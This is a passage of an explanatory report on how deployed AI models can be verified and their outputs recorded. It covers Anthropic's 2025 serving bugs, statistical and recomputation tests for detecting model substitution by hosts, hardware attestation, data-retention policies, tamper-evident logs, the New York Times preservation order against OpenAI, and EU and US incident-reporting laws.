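The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests at Amazon and affecting less than 0.0004% at Google.

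*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier status notice that referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be true of the whole month, but it doesn't show how high the percentage was in the worst hour.

The stray characters came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

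The missing words came from errors in how Claude's next token was chosen. Claude calculates a probability for each possible token, then picks one at random from the likely ones. On the TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from the list. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

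Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one, misrouting 0.8% of a 1,000-question benchmark lowers the expected score only to 79.84%. Chance alone typically moves the score by more than a full point.

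Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. This is the right remedy for the routing fault, because a test on a separate machine never passes through the faulty routing.

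### Changes to the product around the model

The following spring, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to reduce delays, then reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it shipped code meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. The code instead deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its decisions until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, then withdrew it four days later after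 broader tests showed a 3% drop in quality.

Claude Code's users were getting noticeably worse results during those weeks, but a check of the model behind the API would have found nothing wrong. The system prompt, the reasoning setting and the handling of memory all affect behaviour, so developers need to test the product itself if they want the results to apply to it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, since people who use an internal version may never encounter the bugs that customers do.

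### Comparing answers with those of a trusted copy

Anthropic's faults were accidents, but a company that hosts someone else's model may have a reason to change it. It can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If the cleaning shop rents an open-weight model from such a host, the shop sees only the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check. An auditor puts the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, the similarity *k* is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets of answers is

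*D* = average *k* within the host's answers + average *k* within the copy's answers − 2 × average *k* between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the host's answers resemble the copy's as much as they resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. To set a threshold for *D*, the auditor repeatedly calculates it for two sets of answers from the trusted copy. The test flags the host if its *D* is larger than 95% of these values.

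With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking. It was much worse at detecting the smallest loss of precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model). They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

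A flag shows that the answers differ, not that the host cheated. Honest hosts choose different settings for randomness, discourage repeated words to different degrees and add their own system prompts, usually without telling anyone. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. They have a trusted copy of the model read each of the host's answers and calculate how surprising it is:

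*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

Here *s* is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the expected value of that surprise under the model, and σ² is its variance. The researchers then adjust the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the *z* scores of the whole batch center on zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer alike. Answers from a substitute model still tend to stand out, so the test counts answers with a *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

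Mei and colleagues, who work for a company called TokenRhythm, evaluated a test for detecting model substitution. Across 26 endpoints serving the advertised model, for two open models, at most 6.9% of simulated 200-request audits raised a false alarm. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip. Two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison, but Mei and colleagues adapted and ran those tests themselves.

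The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. On long answers from one of the two sources, the test caught it no more than 7% of the time, even when the old version answered a quarter of the requests. This is a serious safety gap because a host that never installed a safety update would still be serving the old version. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% to 99% of audits, which is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to check the weights.

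Quantisation is hard to detect as well. On short answers, Mei and colleagues' test almost never flagged endpoints that run the model at 4-bit precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that detection depends on the model and on the question. If a host answers a share ε of requests with the altered model, and each altered answer gives itself away with probability *q*, the number of requests an auditor needs is about

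*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

where δ is the accepted chance of missing the change. For a very small model, a question with many possible answers gave a *q* of 0.42, so the auditor would need about 72 requests to catch a host that altered 10% of its answers. A question with few possible answers gave a *q* of 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05.

An outsider would probably have missed the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 0.8% of requests. By the same formula, an auditor would have needed about 375 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one misrouted answer, and would then have had to recognise it as misrouted.

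Mei and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies a model by asking about obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge, where each model has its own pattern of right answers and repeatable mistakes. The auditor first records this pattern from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. In its main test, the method detected all 155 substitutions. It also raised no false alarms on 16 unaltered endpoints, though a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. In simulations where a substitute answered only some of the requests, the detection rate reached 95% once that share was 15%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. In a field test of 28 endpoints on six platforms, 7 did not match the advertised model.

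Resellers are a particular concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on tests of mathematics and science. The paper warns that passing does not prove that a reseller is serving the official model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

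### Recomputing an answer

Statistical comparisons need many answers because the same model can give completely different answers to the same question. If the host records the random numbers used to generate an answer, a verifier with the same weights can check that answer by recomputing it.

Even then, the results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with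 randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers.

Their method measures how far each token departs from the expected one. A common way to pick a token is to give every candidate a total

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

and take the highest. Here ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature, and *g*ᵢ is a random number that the verifier can regenerate from a stored starting value called a seed. The verifier computes the same totals and subtracts the total for the host's token from the highest one. The difference is zero if both picked the same token, which happens more than 98% of the time. Rounding errors can reverse a near-tie and leave a small difference, while a wrong model produces larger or more frequent ones.

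To set the tolerance, the researchers ran the approved model on several acceptable combinations of chips and software. They averaged the differences over batches of tokens and judged each detector at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Severe quantisation, from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, was almost perfectly detectable within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. A milder way of saving memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

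Accepting more kinds of hardware makes small faults harder to find. For one of the three models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier used the same setup as the host. Once the researchers accepted two types of chip, the standard version of the test could no longer detect the change. One popular software package differed so much from the others that the researchers left it out of the acceptable group for that model. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are harmless, and a host and its customer may disagree.

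Recomputing takes fairly little extra work. The host only has to store the seed with the answer, preferably in a log where later edits can be detected. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, three to five times as fast as generating it, so rechecking 1% of answers should add less than 1% to the total computing.

Anthropic could use this kind of check to find faulty servers without engineers reading private conversations, because software can do the recomputing and report only the differences. (One of DiFR's co-authors works at Anthropic.) The software would still need the prompts and answers, at least briefly, which may be difficult for customers with zero data retention.

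A host can also store a fingerprint, a compressed record of the model's activations. TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues, who have a competing method, say TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantisation because it uses one tolerance for all models. Their method multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between its own list and the host's. This method detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens.

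Fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, or 2.5 to 10 kilobytes for a 500-token answer. They show that the right model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Recomputing the answer from the seed gives better evidence that the model wrote it, because this also checks how the host picked each token.

These checks require the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can spot-check the host of an open model today by turning randomness off and recomputing the answers. For Claude or ChatGPT, only the developer or an auditor it trusts with the weights could do so.

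### Signed statements from the hardware

Hardware attestation could let outsiders check a closed model without seeing its weights. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the loaded software or weights changes, and signs it with a key that only the hardware holds. Outsiders could then compare the signed hash with the hash of the model that testers examined.

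This works only if somebody recorded the hash during testing. An outside evaluator could publish the hash with the test results, which would let the public reliably match a running model to a tested one. If the protected software includes an output classifier, the statement can show that the server had loaded the classifier too.

The comparison has no statistical error rate, because two hashes either match or they don't. The remaining risks are flaws in the hardware, stolen signing keys and mistakes in the approved software.

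Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that attestation for language models is about two to three years from use. Nvidia already supports protected computing on some of its AI chips, and Google rents out protected machines. But none of the four services in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offers attestation to customers who use its models through an API. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology. Certificates that tie each output to its input, the weights and the protected environment are further off, at roughly five to ten years.

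Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. The host would publish a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and anyone could check it without learning the weights. But generating these proofs is too slow to be practical. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues collected in November 2025, one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days. In September 2026, Ansari still put the cost for leading models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable.

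The methods differ most in whom they depend on and which faults they would catch. The last column below is a judgement based on how each method works, because nobody has tested the methods on Anthropic's faults.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | What a pass establishes | Anthropic's 2025 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Nobody at the host, but the auditor needs a trusted reference | The sampled answers look like the reference model's | Would probably miss the routing fault until late August |
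| Recomputing from a seed | The host stores seeds, and someone with the weights recomputes | The host followed the agreed procedure, within the tolerance | Could catch the stray characters and dropped words, if the trusted copy lacked the bugs |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the host and the developer | The server loaded the approved software and weights | Would miss the dropped words, because Anthropic had approved the faulty code |
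| Cryptographic proof | The host, at enormous computing cost | The stated computation produced the output | Far too slow to use |

When a model gives a harmful answer, these checks can rule out one explanation, that the model served differs from the model tested. This helps an investigator decide whether to look for the fault in the model or in the servers. The checks don't show that an output was safe. If the tested model sometimes tells people to mix two cleaners that are dangerous together, a faithful copy will do the same and still pass every check.

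### How ready these methods are

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern AI models in use, including verification, monitoring (such as counting tokens) and enforcement (such as output filters and account suspensions). Fifteen rely on technology that is commercially available today. Of the other five, attestation and one monitoring method are near-term, cryptographic proofs and certificates for each output need more research, and energy monitoring for each request is speculative.

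The 15 methods counted as deployable include some whose results outsiders cannot trust, because a method counts if a major provider runs the underlying technology. Reports of capability tests qualify, for example, although no provider in the survey signs them cryptographically. Most of the methods that would let an outsider verify a provider's claims independently are among the five that are not ready.

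The ratings are also largely the judgement of Ansari, the sole author. A second rater checked only seven of the 20 methods. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, signing agents' tool calls and monitoring chains of thought. Ansari counts both as deployable, so accepting the second rater's view would reduce the number of deployable methods to 13. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, but neither figure is very informative with only seven cases.

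Ansari also rates each method against different adversaries. The methods do best against ordinary users with few resources, against whom 13 of the 20 are adequate. Against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, checks on which model is running have an advantage over safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, because retraining that removes the behaviour also changes the weights.

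No method is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits give partial protection, and the other seventeen methods are inadequate. Most methods assume that the operator reports honestly and leaves its filters on, but a state with its own servers need not do either. Ansari concludes that other measures, such as hardware controls, export rules and international agreements, would have to address this.

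## What is recorded about a single output, and who can check it

Suppose the cleaning shop's chatbot tells a customer on 1 March that two bathroom cleaners are safe to mix. She mixes them, and the fumes put her in hospital. The shop's owner doubts that the chatbot said this. Proving which model was running can't settle the dispute, because someone must first establish what the chatbot said.

### What each party could establish

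The customer saw only the chatbot's answer. She may have a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, and hers would not show the model's version or the shop's instructions to it. If she asked the same question again, another dangerous answer would support her account, but a correct one would prove little, because the model's answers vary and the shop may have changed its instructions since.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts possible auditors by how much of a system they can typically see. Users and outside researchers see only inputs and outputs. Trusted outside auditors have partial access, regulators have partial or full access, and the company's staff have full access.

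The shop knows its own instructions and which model it asked for, and its software may have saved the question and the answer. It usually can't see how the provider's classifiers scored the exchange. It is also the party she would sue, so it has a reason to discard a record that would hurt its case.

The provider could establish nearly everything while it still has its logs. A court can order either company to hand over records, and a regulator may have similar powers, but neither can obtain text that no longer exists. How much can be checked therefore depends heavily on how soon the customer complains.

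### How long the text lasts

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs (*Your data*). Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). If the shop kept no copy and the customer's lawyer writes on 15 April, 45 days after the answer, the text is probably gone.

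The main exceptions are chats that Anthropic's classifiers flag as breaking its rules. The company keeps the text of these chats for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A classifier that looks for misuse is unlikely to flag bad advice about bathroom cleaners, so Anthropic keeps records of such mistakes for the shortest time. After two years, someone investigating a flagged chat may find a score but no text to check it against.

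Anthropic also keeps data longer when a user sends feedback. It stores the data attached to a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years, and its *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period for personal accounts. Someone who gets a dangerous answer in Claude's own app can therefore preserve the evidence for longer by clicking thumbs-down. The shop's customer can do this only if the shop adds a similar button and saves what she reports.

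Even within one company, the period depends on which interface the shop's software uses.

| Arrangement | How long the provider keeps the text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Up to 30 days, for abuse monitoring |
| OpenAI, Responses | The same, plus a stored response for at least 30 days unless the shop turns this off |
| OpenAI, Conversations | Until the shop deletes it |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not stored on eligible interfaces, with narrow exceptions |
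| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days, with zero data retention for some customers temporarily |

Under zero data retention, OpenAI makes its customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules and for making any reports the law requires. If the shop has a zero data retention agreement and saves nothing itself, the text may be gone once the shopper closes the window. Even under such an agreement, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

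OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted form without human review. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let staff read the content its classifiers flag. An investigator would need to know which arrangement applied on 1 March.

### Moving the logs to the customer

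In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its terms to require business customers who want its most capable models to accept 30 days of data storage, even if they reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only across many requests.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms find it hard to let a supplier store their data. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes as a way to compete with Anthropic. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, but the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering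 Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more.

Anthropic then announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated review of a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage, with alerts going directly to the customer. Anthropic is rolling out the system in phases and, according to its *Covered Models*, offers some customers temporary zero data retention in the meantime. The companies are describing products they want to sell, so their accounts are better evidence of what they intend than of how well the systems work.

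Both designs are sensible ways to look for attackers without exposing a bank's records, but they would be less helpful to the woman in hospital. If a shop used one of them, it would control the storage holding the main copy of the evidence. The shop could delete the file or destroy the key, and the developer might have no text of its own to compare.

### The fields of a useful record

A saved question and answer would still leave much of the dispute unresolved. It wouldn't show whether the shop had told the model to keep its answers cheerful and short, or whether a server fault had dropped the word "not". The table lists the information an investigator would want and who usually has it when a business rents a model, although contracts differ.

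| Field | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | Which answer is in dispute | The shop and the provider |
| Exact model version | Which test results apply | The provider, and sometimes the shop |
| Serving software and hardware | Whether a server fault was to blame | Only the provider |
| System instructions | Whether the shop's wording contributed | The shop, and the provider while its logs last |
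| Input and output, or their fingerprints | What the user asked and read | Whoever stored them |
| Sampling settings and seed | Whether anyone can recompute the answer | The shop has some settings, but the seed is usually missing |
| Tool calls and their results | What an agent read and did | Several companies, each with a part |
| Classifier scores, versions and thresholds | Which safeguards ran | Only the provider |
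| Action taken | Whether the service blocked or changed the answer | The provider, though the shop sees a block |
| Reviewer and decision | Who judged the case, and why | Only the provider, if anyone reviewed it |

The classifier entry should include negative results. If a provider records only the outputs its classifier flags, a missing flag could mean that the classifier found nothing or that it never ran. The entry should also include the threshold, because a score of 0.48 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but would be blocked at 0.4.

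Tool calls are hard to piece together because an agent's work can involve several companies. When an agent sends data to an outside tool through OpenAI's API, the other company's retention policy applies to that data. If the shop's agent orders 4,000 bottles of bleach, the supplier may keep the order, the shop may keep the instruction, and OpenAI may keep the reasoning between the two, each for a different period.

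Identifying the agent is a further problem. Rao and colleagues found that identifiers for agents are neither standardised nor mature. One participant in their workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user on another service. The supplier could then tell from its log whether the agent or the owner placed an order.

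### A log that exposes later changes

Whoever stores the record may also be able to edit it. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people notice. Each record gets a hash, the same kind of code that hardware attestation uses, and each hash also covers the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. Suppose the shop's chatbot has three conversations one evening. The hashes in this example have three characters, though real ones often have 64.

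| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A question about delivery | 4e1 | 4e1 |
| 2. "Yes, those two are safe to mix" | b07 | 92c |
| 3. A question about refunds | d5a | 16f |

At midnight the shop publishes the latest hash, d5a. A month later, someone changes the second record to "No, never mix those two". Its hash becomes 92c. The third hash covers the second, so it also changes, to 16f, even though nobody edited the question about refunds. Anyone who saved d5a can see that the log has changed.

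The shop could recalculate every hash in its own files, but it couldn't withdraw the one it had published. The method therefore depends on the shop publishing the hash somewhere it doesn't control, where everyone sees the same value. If the shop sent one hash to the customer and another to a regulator, it could keep two versions of the log. It could also change anything before publishing the hash at midnight, so more frequent publication is better.

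A chain becomes inconvenient when the log is large. To check an early record against the latest hash, someone has to recalculate every later one, which could mean a billion steps. A tree avoids this. The operator hashes each record separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats the process until a single hash, called the root, is left:

parent = H(left, right)

The operator publishes only the root. To prove that the customer's record is in the log, it gives her the neighbouring hash at each level, and she recalculates the path from her record to the root. The number of levels is the number of times a billion can be halved before reaching one:

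log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9

About 30 hashes are therefore enough. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes less than a kilobyte, and it contains nobody else's conversation. Doubling the log to two billion records adds one more hash. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to catch wrongly issued website certificates, so the technique is well tested.

### Receipts for answers

A hash tree can show that a record is in the log, but a customer whose answer was never logged has no record to look up. It would help if the provider sent a receipt with each answer, signed with its private key. The receipt would state the time, the model version, the safeguards that ran and a hash of the question and answer. If the log later had no matching entry, the receipt would prove that one was missing.

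The receipt could also protect privacy, because the provider could delete the text and keep only the hash. If the customer produced her own copy, anyone could check it against that hash. Short answers such as "Yes" would be easy to guess by hashing likely answers and comparing the results, so the provider should mix in a random number and give the customer that number with the receipt. Her copy would also have to match character for character, so the chat software would have to save the exact text for her.

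A plain receipt needs only ordinary digital signatures, which are already widely used, whereas Ansari considers output certificates years away. The receipt would prove what the provider claimed at the time, but not that the claim was true. That is still valuable, because a company takes a bigger risk by signing a false statement than by staying silent.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't list such receipts among their retention options. The closest thing is Anthropic's log of when its staff open retained conversations. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. When one of a small set of approved reviewers opens one, Anthropic records this in what it calls a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". The log protects customers from inquisitive employees, but it doesn't record whether the safeguards ran on an answer, and outsiders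 must rely on Anthropic's own account of how it works.

OpenAI is working on related technology. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads its Private Stack team, argues that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees about access to data than a written policy can. Tetali also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer who appeals a ban may have to reveal the text that the system was designed to hide.

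### Disputes that an intact log can't settle

The shop could leave a conversation out of its log from the start, and every hash would still match. An outsider can sometimes detect this by comparing the log with a count made for another purpose. For example, providers charge for use, so they keep their own tally. If the provider billed the shop for 10,412 requests in March and the log contains 10,398, 14 are missing from the log.

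False records are harder to catch. If the shop's software shows the customer one answer and logs another, the hash will protect the false version just as it would the true one. A receipt sent directly from the provider to the customer's device would expose the difference, provided the shop's software doesn't interfere with it.

Even a perfect record cannot establish whether the answer was harmful. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false alarms, and the developer replied that it satisfied a different definition of fairness. Better logs would not have resolved this, because the two sides disagreed about which definition to apply, not about the data. The cleaning case is simpler, but somebody still has to test what those two products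 do when mixed, and a doctor has to judge whether the fumes caused the injury.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The case later led to the best-known conflict between keeping AI outputs as evidence and letting users delete them.

In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI objected that this included chats users had chosen to delete. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving output from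 accounts linked to about 90 websites that the news organisations had named.

The parties also disputed how much OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* describes a later request for 120 million, which OpenAI countered with an offer of 20 million. After the news organisations accepted, OpenAI proposed to search those conversations itself and hand over only the ones that involved their work.

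Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this because she found the other conversations relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Her decision also makes sense statistically, since an expert calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles needs the conversations in which it didn't. If OpenAI chose the keywords, the expert would have to trust its choice.

In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". OpenAI said it complied, after removing or masking personal information and restricting what the Times could copy or print. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s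 Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. Comparing logs from before and after a safeguard was introduced can help show whether it worked.

The 20 million conversations ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The separate data covered by the preservation order dates from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), so the two sets don't overlap. Users lost control over their deleted chats for months, and the main sample included none of them. The preserved chats may still matter to the case, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely than others to delete the evidence. But an order for a random sample of deleted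 chats, instead of all of them, would have answered most questions about how common this was, with much less harm to privacy.

### Keeping less and still being able to check

Random sampling is much more useful in a copyright case than in an injury case. If ChatGPT reproduces an article in one conversation in a million, a sample of 20 million conversations should contain about 20 examples. But OpenAI retains tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the chance that the sample includes any particular conversation is at most about 0.2%. A provider that kept only a random sample would probably have no record relating to the cleaning shop's customer.

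Short retention limits the damage from a leak. A service with 100 million conversations a day holds 3 billion if it keeps each for 30 days, and 36.5 billion if it keeps each for a year. But serious cases often surface late. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after OpenAI banned the shooter's account. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most text after 30 days but let a user choose to keep a single exchange for longer, much as a thumbs-down already does at Anthropic. This wouldn't help someone who learned that an answer was wrong only after it had been deleted.

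Storing logs is cheap. If a conversation takes 10 kilobytes and a gigabyte costs two cents a month, holding 3 billion conversations costs about $600 a month. Records of agents could easily be a hundred times larger, but storing them would still cost only $60,000 a month. Protecting the data, answering legal demands for it and paying people to read it cost more than storage. Even so, privacy and security are strong reasons to delete logs, and much better ones than cost.

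Sealed storage is meant to deal with both by encrypting the text so that nobody can read it routinely. If only the shop has the key, it can destroy the evidence by losing the key, and if only the provider has it, users have to trust the provider. Splitting the key between the provider and an independent body, so that neither can open a record alone, would be better for a dispute but would slow urgent investigations.

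A provider could keep the receipts much longer than the text. At half a kilobyte each, receipts for 100 million conversations a day would take up about 18 terabytes a year. Keeping them would still pose a privacy risk, because even a record without text shows who used the service and when. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user. The same risk arises in the New York case, where Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal information. A conversation about someone's job, illness and home town may identify them without a name.

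Access therefore needs some restriction, even for data that looks anonymous. Approved auditors are the most promising option, provided that their appointment doesn't depend on the company and that a log outside its control records every search they make. In the shop's case, such an auditor could look up one record, check its path to the published root and tell both sides what it contained, without showing either anyone else's conversation.

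## Incident reports, logs and audits required after release

An outside auditor can look up a chatbot's answer in a company's log only if the company chooses to give her access or a law requires it to. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some AI developers report serious incidents, and the EU also requires logs for certain uses of AI. But one law may cover an accident that the others don't, and the laws require very little evidence about what an ordinary chatbot told a particular person.

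### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant sets of duties. The first applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system is high-risk because of its use, regardless of the size of its model. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) summarises the main provisions. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how these systems perform after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

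Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The second set applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the largest ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, the shortest being two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

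California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026). The table compares the EU's two sets of duties with the California and New York laws.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
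|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of systems for listed uses | Developers of models presumed risky above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts as an incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by a model | Broadly as in California |
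| Deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | A national authority | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish the report | No duty to publish the report | An anonymised yearly summary | A yearly report by that office |
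| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Even when no incident has occurred, California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are due to Cal OES every three months, though its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule.

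### One accident under two laws

Suppose the cleaning shop is in Dublin, and the woman who mixed the two bathroom cleaners spends a week in intensive care. A chatbot that answers questions about cleaning products is not a high-risk system, so the shop has no duty to report the incident. The developer of the underlying model might have to report it, if the model is large enough to count as a systemic risk. The Code covers serious harm to a person's health and gives the developer 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved.

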